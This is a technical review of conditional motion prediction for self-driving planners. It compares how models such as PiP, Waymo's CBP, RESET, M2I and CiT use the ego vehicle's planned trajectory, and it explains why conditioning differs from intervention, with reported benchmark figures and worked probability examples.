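Measurements by Khandelwal and colleagues help to show how much knowing a car's path improves a forecast. They selected about 350 "blind turns" from Argoverse, a dataset of recorded urban driving, in which a car drove straight for the two observed seconds and then turned or changed lanes in the next three. WIMP normally chooses the polyline by a rule based on the car's past motion. Supplying the best polyline in hindsight instead reduced the final error of the best of six forecasts from 3.52 to 2.46 metres, and the miss rate, the share of cases in which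 that error exceeds two metres, from 49% to 33%.

Even with the best available path, WIMP missed a third of the turns. Some of these misses presumably come from timing, since the polyline doesn't show how much the car slows before it turns. The model also sometimes produces forecasts that don't follow the polyline.

Khandelwal and colleagues also changed the surrounding traffic by hand. When they replaced a moving car with a stopped one, the predicted final speed of the car behind it fell from 10.3 to 3.3 metres per second. In another scene, with a stopped vehicle just beyond the junction, the model no longer predicted a right turn. These responses are sensible, but they come from individual scenes, and no recording shows what the drivers would have done in the altered traffic.

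Timed points are the other intermediate input. In *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called CiT on highway recordings, giving it the ego vehicle's next five seconds of motion at five positions per second. In testing, they supplied only one position per second, arguing that a planner or even an indicator light can provide such a rough plan. One position per second would be enough to tell plan A from plan B at the intersection.

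One version of the model uses only the surrounding cars' past, and a second also receives points from the ego vehicle's future. The second version's root-mean-square error over five seconds was 1.39 on HighD, a set of German motorway recordings, compared with 1.55 for the first. On NGSIM, a set of American motorway recordings, the error fell only from 1.98 to 1.95, and the likelihood that the model assigned to the true trajectories got worse. The second version also combines its inputs differently, so the ego points may not account for all of the improvement on HighD.

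The rough plan was also more accurate than a real plan would be, since Zhao and colleagues took its points from the path the ego vehicle actually drove. They give no score for the same network with all 25 positions, so the effect of dropping four out of five is unknown.

### One network, either input

Scene Transformer accepts either a goal or a full trajectory for the ego vehicle, but the paper doesn't compare how accurately it predicts the other agents with each input. That comparison could have shown how much a full trajectory adds to a goal.

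In the first version of their paper, Ngiam and colleagues took pairs of interacting agents from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and gave the network one agent's complete eight-second trajectory. The other agent's minADE fell from 1.34 to 1.25 metres, about 7%. When they gave the network the ego vehicle's goal, they measured only that vehicle's own error, which roughly halved at low speeds.

The two results therefore concern different agents and don't show that a trajectory helps more than a goal. The 7% may also understate the benefit of the trajectory, because minADE ignores changes in how likely each forecast is. Ngiam and colleagues caution that averages over a dataset miss such subtleties, and the interactive Waymo recordings lack the labels needed to pick out the relevant scenes.

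A goal can include more than a position. A visible cell in Scene Transformer's grid also contains velocity and heading, so if the goal cell is filled in like any other, it gives the ego vehicle's speed on arrival. At the intersection, plan A ends at 6 metres per second and plan B at 14, so this kind of goal would distinguish them, but position alone would not. A comparison between goals and trajectories would have to specify which kind of goal it used.

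### When a goal is enough

Given the ego vehicle's goal, the mutual information between its planned motion and what other road users will do can't exceed the uncertainty about either one. If either uncertainty is small, conditioning on the goal is enough.

In sparse traffic, other vehicles' motion hardly depends on what the ego vehicle does. A car 100 metres ahead on an otherwise empty road will do the same thing whichever plan the ego vehicle follows. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Goal-oriented Trajectory Prediction for Interacting Vehicles with Vectorized Representation*, found that the two cars they wanted to study in each Argoverse scene rarely interacted, so they also used the Waymo data and recordings of more than 23,000 cut-ins from Beijing. On Argoverse, a model that receives only a goal could score as well as a trajectory-conditioned one because there is so little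 interaction to predict.

The goal also suffices when there is only one sensible way to reach it. A car in a queue on a single-lane road has to follow the car in front, so its end point nearly fixes its speed profile. The goal also leaves little open over short horizons. If a car must be at the point it would reach in T seconds at constant speed, and can't accelerate or brake harder than a, it can get ahead of or behind its constant-speed position by at most about 0.086 · a · T² along the way. With a limit of 2 metres per second squared, that is 0.7 metres over two seconds and 6.2 metres over six. The larger deviation is enough to change who goes first at a junction, so conditioning on the full trajectory matters more for longer forecasts.

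Li and colleagues assume that one car's goal, without its whole trajectory, is generally almost enough to predict how a second car interacting with it will behave. This assumption is related to the broader idea that drivers respond to intent more than to exact motion. Their model picks a goal for the first car, then a goal for the second car given the first, and only then moves both forward step by step, each reacting to the other's last predicted position. Timing can therefore change how the second car drives to its end point but not which end point the model picked for it. At the intersection, the crossing car would reach different end points by yielding and by driving through, so the model would have chosen between them before working out which car arrives first.

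## Giving the predictor the whole planned trajectory

A trajectory-conditioned predictor receives the whole candidate trajectory, including its timing. In most such predictors, encoder networks turn the past tracks, the lane map and the candidate trajectory into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise them. A fusion stage combines these vectors, so that each nearby car's features also depend on the ego vehicle's planned positions. A decoder then turns each car's features into a distribution over its future positions.

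The planner runs this predictor once for each candidate trajectory. At the intersection where plans A and B led to the same goal, a predictor that had learned the drivers' reactions correctly would give a 90% chance of yielding under plan A and 10% under plan B. The planner could then evaluate each plan using the forecast made for that plan.

Learning those reactions is difficult because a recording contains only one ego trajectory per scene. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) relies on the network to learn from many scenes in which the ego vehicle did different things, and to generalize to new scenes. During training, the "planned" trajectory is the one the ego vehicle went on to drive. Researchers usually test with that trajectory too.

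### PiP: forecasts for motorway lane changes

PiP (planning-informed trajectory prediction) was an early model of this type. Song, Ding and colleagues (2020) started from the problem that PRECOG's goal input does not specify timing.

PiP forecasts the vehicles in an area about 61 metres long and 11 metres wide around the ego vehicle. For each of these target vehicles, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time) encodes the past tracks of the target and its neighbours as vectors. PiP places each neighbour's vector on a grid of 25 by 5 cells centred on the target, in the cell where that neighbour is now. A separate LSTM encodes the ego vehicle's planned trajectory, and PiP places the resulting vector on a second grid. This LSTM reads the plan backwards so that the near future has more influence, because Song and colleagues reasoned that the near part of a plan is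 more reliable. Convolutional layers process both grids, and a pooling layer merges them.

A second module, target fusion, lets the forecasts of the surrounding cars depend on each other. It puts the features of all the target cars on one grid centred on the ego vehicle and runs a convolutional network over it. The decoder then considers six manoeuvres for each car: keeping its lane, changing left or changing right, each with normal driving or braking. With m for a manoeuvre and i for a car, the forecast is

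p(Y | H, x) = Πᵢ Σₘ p(m | H, x) · p(Yᵢ | m, H, x)

The plan x appears in both factors. It can make braking more likely, and it can also change how hard the car brakes.

Song and colleagues trained and tested PiP on NGSIM and HighD, which are recordings of American and German motorways, using three seconds of past motion to forecast the next five. The table gives the root-mean-square error in metres for the most probable manoeuvre, with and without the plan as input.

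| Seconds ahead | NGSIM, no plan | NGSIM, plan | HighD, no plan | HighD, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 2.88 | 1.86 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 4.04 | 2.81 | 2.63 |

Giving PiP the plan makes almost no difference to its prediction error one second ahead but lowers the error by 5% to 6% at five seconds. This fits the idea that two plans need time to diverge before other drivers respond to them differently. Most of PiP's gain over its stripped-down versions comes from the plan. Removing target fusion instead of the plan raised the five-second error from 4.04 to 4.07 metres on NGSIM and left it unchanged on HighD.

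Song and colleagues trained the network on the ego vehicle's exact recorded path but gave it a coarser one in testing. For the coarser path, they kept one position per second and fitted a smooth curve through those positions, of a type that planners commonly use. They did this because a recorded path is the result of many rounds of replanning, whereas a real predictor has only the current plan.

The PiP paper also tests whether its forecasts are sensible for plans that nobody drove. The test replaced the ego vehicle's trajectory in recorded scenes with one from an existing planner and animated PiP's forecast of the surrounding cars. Twenty-five people then watched 20 pairs of videos, each pairing the real traffic with the simulated version, and picked the one that looked unreasonable. They picked the simulated video in 261 of 500 judgements (52.2%), which is within one standard error of chance,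 so the forecasts looked natural to viewers. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because a viewer who sees a car brake smoothly can't tell whether that driver would really have braked.

Song and colleagues proposed that a planner generate many candidate trajectories, get one forecast for each, and choose the best pair of trajectory and forecast. They showed examples but didn't run the planner, so their results cover only forecasting.

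### Waymo's conditional behaviour prediction

Tolstaya and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, built a predictor for city and suburban streets. They call the task conditional behaviour prediction. The trajectory given to the network, called the query, can belong to any car in the scene.

The network outputs a Gaussian mixture. It predicts K possible trajectories for each target car, with K = 287, and gives each one a probability πₖ. Around every position on a trajectory it also predicts a bell curve, with mean μ and covariance Σ, that expresses the remaining uncertainty:

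p(Y | H, x) = Σₖ πₖ(H, x) · Πₜ N(yₜ; μₜᵏ(H, x), Σₜᵏ(H, x))

The query can change the trajectories, their probabilities and the spread around each one. At the left turn, it might raise the probability of a "yield" trajectory from 0.275 to 0.8 and change where the yielding car slows down.

PRECOG moves all the cars forward together, one step at a time, while Waymo's network takes in the whole query at once and produces the whole forecast in one pass. Tolstaya and colleagues preferred this because errors build up in step-by-step forecasts and they considered relying on random samples risky in a safety-critical system.

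For each example, the training procedure finds which of the network's K trajectories ends closest to where the car actually went. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make that trajectory more probable and to fit the bell curves more tightly around the recorded positions. An extra penalty discourages probable forecasts that put two cars in the same place at the same time.

In each training scene, Tolstaya and colleagues picked one vehicle at random as the query car. The network received that vehicle's recorded future in 95% of the samples and no query in the other 5%, a split they chose by cross-validation. The samples without a query allow the same network to make marginal predictions too. Using one network makes the conditional and marginal forecasts easier to compare, because two separately trained networks would also differ for reasons unrelated to the query.

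The data came from Waymo's fleet and covered 19 million scenarios, about 18 years of continuous driving. The network received two seconds of the past and forecast 15 seconds for up to 20 of the nearest vehicles. Tolstaya and colleagues tested it on more than eight million pairs of query car and target car, and varied where the query entered the network. In early fusion, the encoder receives the query together with the scene, while in late fusion only the last stage receives it, a graph neural network that refines already decoded trajectories. Errors are measured in metres over the six most probable trajectories.

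| Query | Weighted ADE | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.486 | 1.207 |
| Early fusion | 3.142 | 1.170 |
| Late fusion | 3.469 | 1.209 |
| Early and late | 3.160 | 1.172 |

These differences are not noise, since the standard errors for the weighted ADE are below 0.002 metres. Early fusion lowers the weighted ADE by 10% but minADE by only 3%. Because minADE ignores probabilities, the query seems to help mainly by moving probability towards a trajectory the network already proposed.

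The 10% may overstate the benefit somewhat. Tolstaya and colleagues describe it as a comparison between marginal and conditional predictions from the trained model. Only one in twenty of its training samples was for marginal prediction, so a network trained for that alone might have done better without a query. Some of the gain may also not come from drivers reacting to each other, since knowing one car's motion also helps predict another's when both slow down for the same red light.

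On Argoverse, the gain was much smaller. Giving the network the recording vehicle's future lowered minADE by less than a centimetre, from 0.7488 to 0.7409 metres, or about 1% (Tolstaya and colleagues report 0.8%). The Argoverse forecasts cover three seconds instead of 15, and even on Waymo's data the gain in minADE was only 3%. Li and colleagues' finding that cars in Argoverse rarely interact is also consistent with a small gain.

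### Where the plan should enter the network

Late fusion suits planning because the network can process the scene once and repeat only its last stages for each candidate plan. But it barely helped in Waymo's network. Huang and colleagues trained a transformer on about 10,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to forecast the motion of the ten nearest road users five seconds ahead. Early fusion improved accuracy by roughly 10% over the same network without a plan. Late fusion made the forecasts less accurate than having no plan, and so did combining early and late fusion, although that combination had worked well in Waymo's network.

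Schmidt, Huissel and colleagues (2023), in *RESET*, found a design in which late fusion works. Their network assigns a probability to each trajectory on a fixed list, whereas the usual decoder computes the coordinates of each forecast trajectory. To build the list, they took 15,000 recorded trajectories and repeatedly added whichever one most reduced the average distance from each of the 15,000 to its nearest entry. They made one list of 1,000 trajectories for vehicles and motorcycles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

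They tested several ways of adding the ego vehicle's recorded future on Argoverse 2, a newer version of the dataset, with five seconds of past motion and a six-second forecast. The table shows the final displacement error in metres for the most probable forecast and for the best of six. The last column gives the share of the network's parameters that a planner would have to rerun for each new candidate.

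| Where the plan enters | Top forecast | Best of six | Rerun per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 5.54 | 2.28 | none |
| Lane features, version 1 | 8.88 | 3.92 | 83% |
| Lane features, version 2 | 5.59 | 2.31 | 83% |
| Cars' features, before they meet the map | 5.28 | 2.23 | 83% |
| Cars' features, after they meet the map | 5.29 | 2.26 | 64% |
| The same, with a smaller decoder | 5.31 | 2.26 | 41% |
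| Appended just before the decoder | 5.36 | 2.28 | 62% |

Late fusion into the cars' features is almost as accurate as early fusion, and with the smaller decoder it halves the part of the model that has to run again. Early fusion into the lane features gave no improvement in one version and raised the error by 60% in the other. Which features the plan joins seems to matter at least as much as how early it joins them.

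Schmidt and colleagues don't explain why late fusion works with a fixed list. One possibility is that the fixed list makes the last layers' task easier, since they only need to shift probability between existing trajectories, not redraw any. The Waymo results suggest that most of the benefit comes from shifting probability in this way.

The gain is modest, at 5% for the top forecast and 2% for the best of six, but the effect is larger in some scenes. In one, a car stands behind a row of parked vehicles, and without a plan the most probable forecast is that it pulls out to pass them. When the network receives a plan in which the ego vehicle approaches quickly from behind, the most probable forecast is that the car waits, as it did in the recording.

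RESET did not include a planner. *HYPE* (Yu, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares two authors with RESET, describes a planner that also feeds the ego vehicle's proposed path into the decoder.

### A score for how strongly two cars interact

A network that can forecast with and without a query can also measure how much one car's motion affects the forecast of another. Tolstaya and colleagues derived their interactivity score in three steps, which the left-turn example can illustrate. In it, 30% of drivers turn and 70% wait. The oncoming driver yields to 80% of those who turn and 5% of those who wait, so the marginal probability of yielding is 0.275.

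The first step looks back at a recording. If car A drove x and car B did y, the change in log-likelihood is

ΔLL = log₂ p(y | H, x) − log₂ p(y | H)

If A turned and B yielded, this is log₂(0.8 / 0.275) = 1.54 bits, so knowing A's path made B's behaviour much less surprising. If A turned and B drove on, it is log₂(0.2 / 0.725) = −1.86 bits, so knowing A's path made B's behaviour more surprising.

A planner doesn't yet know what B will do. The second step therefore averages ΔLL over B's possible responses to x, which gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the conditional and the marginal forecast:

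D(x) = Σ_y p(y | H, x) · log₂ [ p(y | H, x) / p(y | H) ]

This is 0.8 × 1.54 − 0.2 × 1.86 = 0.86 bits for turning and 0.25 bits for waiting. Turning has the larger effect because, in the marginal forecast, B is already more likely than not to drive on.

The third step averages over what A might do, weighted by how likely each option is:

I = Σₓ p(x | H) · D(x)

Here that is 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.43 bits. Multiplying out the terms turns the formula into the mutual information between the two futures:

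I = Σₓ Σ_y p(x, y | H) · log₂ [ p(x, y | H) / ( p(x | H) · p(y | H) ) ]

This expression is symmetric in A and B, so the score measures how strongly the two cars' futures depend on each other but not which driver is responding to which.

With 287 possible trajectories per car, the network can't compute the sum exactly. It takes the six most probable marginal trajectories of A, forecasts B's behaviour for each, draws samples from those forecasts, and averages the log-ratios, weighted by the probabilities of A's trajectories. The calculation uses only past observations, so a car could run it while driving.

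Tolstaya and colleagues then tested whether the score identifies pairs in which the query improves the forecast. For 8.9 million pairs, they compared the score with the drop in weighted ADE when the network received the query car's recorded future. Pairs with high scores were much more likely to show a large drop. In one such pair, the marginal forecast was that a car would likely cross an intersection, but the forecast with the query was that it would yield, which it did. Most pairs scored low, as expected if most cars in a scene interact little with each other.

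The average drop in error became smaller again among the pairs with the very highest scores. Many of these pairs were cars standing close together and hardly moving. Each could strongly affect the other, but since neither travelled far, the error in metres could not fall by much. The divergence D(x) for the path A actually took predicted large drops even better than the score did, but computing it requires knowing the future.

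### Choosing which cars to pay attention to

A scene in Waymo's data typically contains 10 to 32 cars, few of which matter to the ego vehicle. Tolstaya and colleagues tested whether they could use the score to identify those few. They kept the N cars with the highest scores, removed the rest, and measured how much worse the network predicted the ego vehicle's path. For comparison, they did the same with the N nearest cars.

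Selecting cars by score worked better than selecting them by distance up to N = 4, but distance worked better beyond that. One example suggests why the score helps at small N. Selecting by score picked the cars directly ahead of and behind the ego vehicle, while selecting by distance picked cars several lanes away that were unlikely to interact with it. When N is larger, the nearest cars probably include the important ones anyway.

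In a second experiment, the network still saw the less important cars but no longer forecast their motion. Its forecast of the ego vehicle improved, provided it still forecast at least the three highest-scoring cars. Both experiments measure how well a network predicts the ego vehicle, not how well the vehicle drives, and neither used conditional forecasts.

Interactivity scores can also be checked against people's judgements. *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (Ding, Veer and colleagues, 2025) had five people each compare 1,000 pairs of nuScenes scenes and choose the more interactive scene in each pair. A model trained on their answers ranked the validation scenes, and the paper compares that ranking with the rankings from many candidate scores. Like Tolstaya and colleagues' score, all of these compare forecasts made under different versions of one car's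 motion.

Simple rules, including the distance to the nearest car, had a rank correlation below 0.3 with the model's ranking. The best score, with a correlation of 0.83, came from replacing the car's recent track with other short manoeuvres from the dataset and comparing the resulting forecasts by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead gave 0.79. Conditioning one of the two forecasts on a predicted future of the car, as Tolstaya and colleagues do, gave 0.81 with the Wasserstein distance.

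Ding and colleagues found that changing the past generally worked better than conditioning on the future. They suspect that networks trained with a future trajectory as input pick up information that reveals the answer, and then handle unfamiliar futures badly. The differences are small, though, and the ranking used for comparison came from a model, which may share some biases with the forecasting networks it was used to evaluate.

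Distance is therefore a good way to pick a dozen relevant cars within a scene but a poor way to find interactive scenes. Cars in a stationary queue, for example, are close together but interact little.

### Conditioning on a car whose future is uncertain

The ego vehicle's plan is available to its own predictor. The plans of other cars are not, but one car's forecast can still serve as the input for another's. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *M2I*, use this to forecast pairs of interacting cars. They call the car that goes first the influencer and the one that responds the reactor, and assume that the influencer takes no account of the reactor:

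p(Y_I, Y_R | H) ≈ p(Y_I | H) · p(Y_R | H, Y_I)

M2I first predicts which of two cars is the influencer and which is the reactor, or whether they are independent. The training labels come from a rule applied to the recordings. If the two paths come close together, the car that reaches that point later is the reactor, and if they never do, the cars are independent. The network's predictions matched these labels in 90% of cases. M2I then forecasts several trajectories for the influencer and, for each of these, several responses by the reactor. It keeps the six most probable combinations.

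Sun and colleagues' tests show how much the quality of the input affects eight-second predictions for reacting vehicles on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| What the predictor is given about the influencer | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past only | 1.70 | 3.45 | 23% |
| Recorded future | 1.46 | 2.43 | 12% |
| Most probable predicted future | 1.75 | 3.49 | 25% |

Conditioning on the influencer's recorded future lowers the final error by 30%, but conditioning on the best guess at that future makes the forecast slightly worse than using no future. Sun and colleagues attribute this to errors in the influencer's forecast. Training the conditional predictor only on correct influencer trajectories may have made the problem worse. M2I recovers much of the loss by keeping several possible influencer trajectories. For pairs of vehicles, its joint final error was 5.49 metres, compared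 with 6.26 metres for combining two marginal forecasts.

M2I's 14% drop in minADE with the recorded future is twice the 7% that Ngiam and colleagues measured on interacting pairs from the same dataset. The difference may arise because M2I was tested only on cars that the rule labelled as reactors, which would be expected to benefit most, but the two networks also differ.

A planner has an advantage over M2I because it can give the predictor the exact candidate trajectory it is evaluating. But the ego vehicle may replan a fraction of a second later and follow a different trajectory. Tests that use the ego vehicle's recorded future don't include this mismatch between planned and driven motion, so the gains they measure are probably close to the best case.

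### How rough the plan can be

Zhao and colleagues write that CiT can work from a rough plan, whereas earlier methods need a precise trajectory. But Song and colleagues had already tested PiP on the same two datasets with planned positions one second apart.

CiT's contribution is more in how it combines the information. It builds one set of features from the surrounding cars' past and another from the ego vehicle's future, then corrects each using the other through cross-attention, which uses one set of features to select what is relevant in another. On NGSIM, a variant with ordinary attention and about the same number of parameters had an average error over five seconds of 1.95 metres. Cross-attention lowered it to 1.76, and adding a module that weights the two sources by importance lowered it to 1.67.

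| Average error, metres | Uses the ego plan? | NGSIM | HighD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiP | yes | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| BAT | no | 1.74 | not reported |
| C2F-TP | no | 1.75 | 1.14 |
| CiT | yes | 1.67 | 1.06 |

CiT is 21% more accurate than PiP on NGSIM and 14% on HighD. BAT and C2F-TP, two newer models that don't use the ego vehicle's plan, also beat PiP comfortably, so most of the progress since 2020 has come from better networks. CiT's lead over the best model without a plan is 4% on NGSIM and 7% on HighD. On NGSIM, it leads only at longer forecasts. One second ahead, CiT's error was 0.43 metres and BAT's was 0.23, but at five seconds CiT's was 3.23 metres and BAT's was 3.62.

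These comparisons don't isolate the plan, since Zhao and colleagues never tested the finished network without it.

There is no common measure of how much the ego vehicle's plan improves predictions. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that benchmarks still typically evaluate forecasts made without the plan. The strongest general predictors are mostly built for those benchmarks, and Distelzweig and colleagues observe that conditional predictors trained together with a planner are often less accurate. Adding a plan can therefore improve a network's predictions and still leave them less accurate than those of a better network without one.

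### Plans unlike anything in the recordings

A planner needs forecasts for candidate trajectories that human drivers rarely choose, and training data for these is scarce. Two papers describe the same behaviour in this situation but interpret it differently.

Song and colleagues gave PiP a series of increasingly aggressive lane changes in dense traffic. For the most aggressive one, PiP predicted that another car would collide with the ego vehicle. The training recordings contained no collisions, so the researchers took this as a sign that the network generalises well and can warn a planner of danger.

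Huang and colleagues also saw forecast collisions when they tried different candidate trajectories for the ego vehicle. They concluded that the predicted cars had failed to react to some candidates because those were too far from normal driving. They considered the harm limited, since the planner would reject any candidate with a forecast collision and so stay close to how people drive.

Neither reading can be checked against a recording. If a real driver behind the ego vehicle would have braked in time, the forecast collision is a false alarm, and the planner rejects a lane change that would have worked. Conditioning was supposed to prevent this kind of overcaution. The opposite error is more dangerous and harder to notice. If a network wrongly forecasts that a driver will make room, the candidate trajectory looks safe and the planner may choose it.

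As a partial safeguard, Tolstaya and colleagues suggest checking how probable the candidate plan is under the marginal forecast before trusting the conditional prediction. This check would flag unusual plans but would not predict how other drivers would respond to them.

### One future per candidate in current systems

The practice of making a separate forecast for each candidate trajectory has since spread to end-to-end driving systems, in which one network turns camera images into a plan. These networks often forecast learned features of the whole future scene instead of the paths of individual cars.

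*ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) compares a version that forecasts a separate future for each candidate trajectory with one in which all candidates share a single future. Sharing lowered a composite planning score from 91.6 to 89.1, though it improved one component of that score. Forecasting a single step instead of several lowered the score by 1.6 points.

*TrajWAM* (2026) gained about as much forecast accuracy from conditioning on the trajectory as the earlier path predictors did. The squared error of its forecast features fell by 4%, from 0.03110 to 0.02985, and its driving score on 120 simulated routes rose from 82.30 to 86.40. Without conditioning, its forecast was only about 2% better than assuming that the scene would not change. Separating parts of the network then raised the driving score to 88.45 but made the forecast slightly less accurate, with an error of 0.03020. The driving score rose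 in both comparisons but forecast accuracy improved in only one, so a change of a few percent in forecast error is a poor guide to how much conditioning helps a planner.

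## Seeing a plan versus carrying it out

In recorded traffic, drivers decide when to go partly by watching whether others are giving way. The trajectory a driver chose is therefore evidence about what the other cars were already doing, and a trajectory-conditioned model learns to use that evidence because it improves the forecast. A planner's candidate trajectories provide no such evidence, because they come from a list of options, and a trajectory can be on that list whether or not an oncoming driver is slowing down.

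Suppose the ego vehicle is waiting to turn left and an oncoming driver yields half the time. In the recordings, drivers in the ego vehicle's position go 90% of the time if the other car yields and 10% of the time if it doesn't, so they go in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other car yields, given that the ego vehicle goes, is

p(yield | go) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.9

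In the recordings, observing that the ego vehicle goes raises the probability that the oncoming driver yields from 0.5 to 0.9, so a model trained on enough of them would forecast 0.9. But if a planner makes the ego vehicle go at the same moment as the oncoming driver decides, that driver has had nothing to react to, and the probability of yielding is still 0.5. The planner would then predict that the other car keeps coming one time in ten, when it actually does so one time in two.

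The more careful the recorded drivers were, the more the model overstates the ego vehicle's influence. Seeing the ego vehicle go multiplies the odds that the other car yields by 0.9/0.1 = 9. If drivers had gone in only 1% of the cases where the other car kept coming, the factor would be 90 and the forecast 0.989. If they had gone regardless of the other car, the factor would be 1 and the forecast would be correct. The recorded turns were safe because the drivers looked first, and a planner that commits to the turn based on the forecast loses that protection.

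Real drivers also react to the ego vehicle, so recordings reflect both reaction and selection. Either could explain the gap between the 80% and 5% yielding rates in the earlier left-turn example, and the percentages alone aren't enough to separate them.

### Conditioning and intervening

In Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference, do(x) means setting a variable to x regardless of what would normally determine it. The conditional distribution p(Y | H, x) describes the other agents when the ego vehicle is observed to drive x, while the interventional distribution p(Y | H, do(x)), which a planner needs, describes them when the ego vehicle is made to drive x. In the example, p(yield | go) is 0.9 and p(yield | do(go)) is 0.5.

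The same mistake can arise whenever a model learns from an expert's recorded actions and then chooses actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without seeing what the expert knew, predicts a 100% chance of a prize whichever box is opened. That is correct when the expert chooses. If the model picks a box at random and conditions on its own choice, it still predicts 100%, although the true chance is 50%.

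Ortega and colleagues add that choosing a goal is also an action, so conditioning on a desired goal can produce the same false evidence. If a goal-conditioned model has learned that ego vehicles reach the far side of a junction mostly when others yield, it will predict yielding whenever a planner enters that goal. PRECOG limits the problem by sampling the other agents' latent variables independently of the goal.

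Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, applied Pearl's distinction to trajectory-conditioned models. They represent two cars as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In recorded traffic, arrows run from both cars' states at one step to both cars' states at the next, since each driver watches the other. If a planner fixes the ego vehicle's trajectory, the ego vehicle's states no longer depend on the other car, so they delete every arrow that leads into an ego state.

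With xₜ for the ego vehicle's state at step t and yₜ for the other car's, and with both starting states known, the two networks give

seeing: p(y | x) = (1/C) · Πₜ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ)

doing: p(y | do(x)) = Πₜ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ)

C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor p(xₜ₊₁ | yₜ, xₜ), which appears only when the plan is seen rather than carried out, is the probability that an ordinary driver would make the ego vehicle's next move, given what the other car is doing. An ordinary driver rarely accelerates across the path of a car that is holding its speed, so the factor favours futures in which the other car has already slowed. It therefore brings into the forecast the assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, which Trautman objected to in crowds.

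The same factor produces future leakage, in which later ego states influence the forecast of other agents' earlier behavior. If the plan has the ego vehicle crossing at second three, conditioning on it raises the predicted probability that the other car brakes at second one. When the model treats the plan as carried out rather than observed, the other car's state at each step depends only on what has happened before it.

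### A simulated crossing

Tang and colleagues simulated two cars approaching a point where their paths cross. Both follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the distance to whatever it must stop for. The car that would reach the point sooner at its current speed has priority and drives on, and the other treats the point as an obstacle. A random acceleration with a standard deviation of 4 metres per second squared makes each run different.

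Both cars start 15 metres from the point. The human drives at 8 metres per second and the robot, which plays the ego vehicle, at 5, so the human has priority at first. The robot's aggressive plan is to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second and then hold that speed. Without the random term, the two cars would reach the point almost together, about 1.8 seconds after the start.

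Both distributions were estimated over two seconds with 10,000 simulation trials. In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot executes the plan, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and the cars can collide. Even when the human yields, they start braking much later than in the conditional forecast.

The conditional forecast becomes so one-sided because of the driver model's equations. Suppose the robot is doing 10 metres per second with 8 metres to go. If it has priority, the formula gives no acceleration, and the robot holds its speed with a random term of zero. If the human has priority, the formula gives braking at 9 metres per second squared, and the robot holds its speed only if the random term cancels this. That takes a draw 2.25 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 13 times less probable than zero. At the next step, with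 6 metres to go, the required draw is about 3,000 times less probable than zero. Conditioning multiplies each run's weight by factors of this kind, so runs in which the human keeps priority count for almost nothing.

This example shows that the error can be large enough to make a collision course look safe. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose a plan that an ordinary driver would almost never follow in that position. For a plan that fits the situation, the extra factor would vary less between runs and the two forecasts would be closer.

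### The leak in Trajectron++

To look for the problem in real traffic, Tang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a widely used forecasting model by Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020). It forecasts the motion of cars and pedestrians and can take the ego vehicle's planned motion as an input. The model represents each road user's high-level behaviour by a latent variable with 25 possible values. A recurrent decoder then produces accelerations and steering rates step by step, which the model integrates into a path. A bidirectional LSTM summarises the ego plan by reading it both forwards and backwards, so the summary contains information from the whole horizon.

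They reported that the plan significantly reduced distance errors on nuScenes, even with the ego vehicle excluded from the scores. But the likelihood score, which measures how improbable the recorded path is under the forecast, didn't improve over the first three seconds.

The ego vehicle's future enters Trajectron++ through three channels.

- Decoder: each step of the recurrent decoder receives the ego state for that step. This respects the order of events.
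- Training encoder: a network that sees the recorded futures helps the model learn its latent variable. The model uses it only in training, so it can't affect a forecast made on the road.
- Latent prior: the summary of the whole plan helps set the probabilities of the 25 behaviours. The model samples one behaviour before it forecasts the first step, so an ego state six seconds ahead can change what another car does in the first second.

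To measure how much the latent prior leaks, the researchers split the six-second ego plan into three two-second segments and examined only the forecast for the first two seconds. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors. A segment's Shapley value is the average improvement in the forecast from giving the model that segment's true states, taken over every order of adding the segments. The model receives samples of the ego vehicle's possible motion in place of any missing segment, drawn from a version of Trajectron++ that takes no plan. If events in the model affect only what comes after them, the two later segments should have a value of zero.

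They compared the original model with a version whose latent-prior channel was masked. The table shows, in metres, how much each segment improved the forecast for the first two seconds.

| Ego states from | ADE, original | ADE, masked | FDE, original | FDE, masked | Likelihood, original | Likelihood, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | 0.0148 | 0.0053 | 0.0332 | 0.0156 | 0.0636 | 0.0119 |
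| 2–4 s | 0.0049 | 0.0000 | 0.0117 | 0.0000 | 0.0192 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 s | 0.0044 | 0.0000 | 0.0109 | 0.0000 | 0.0179 | 0.0001 |

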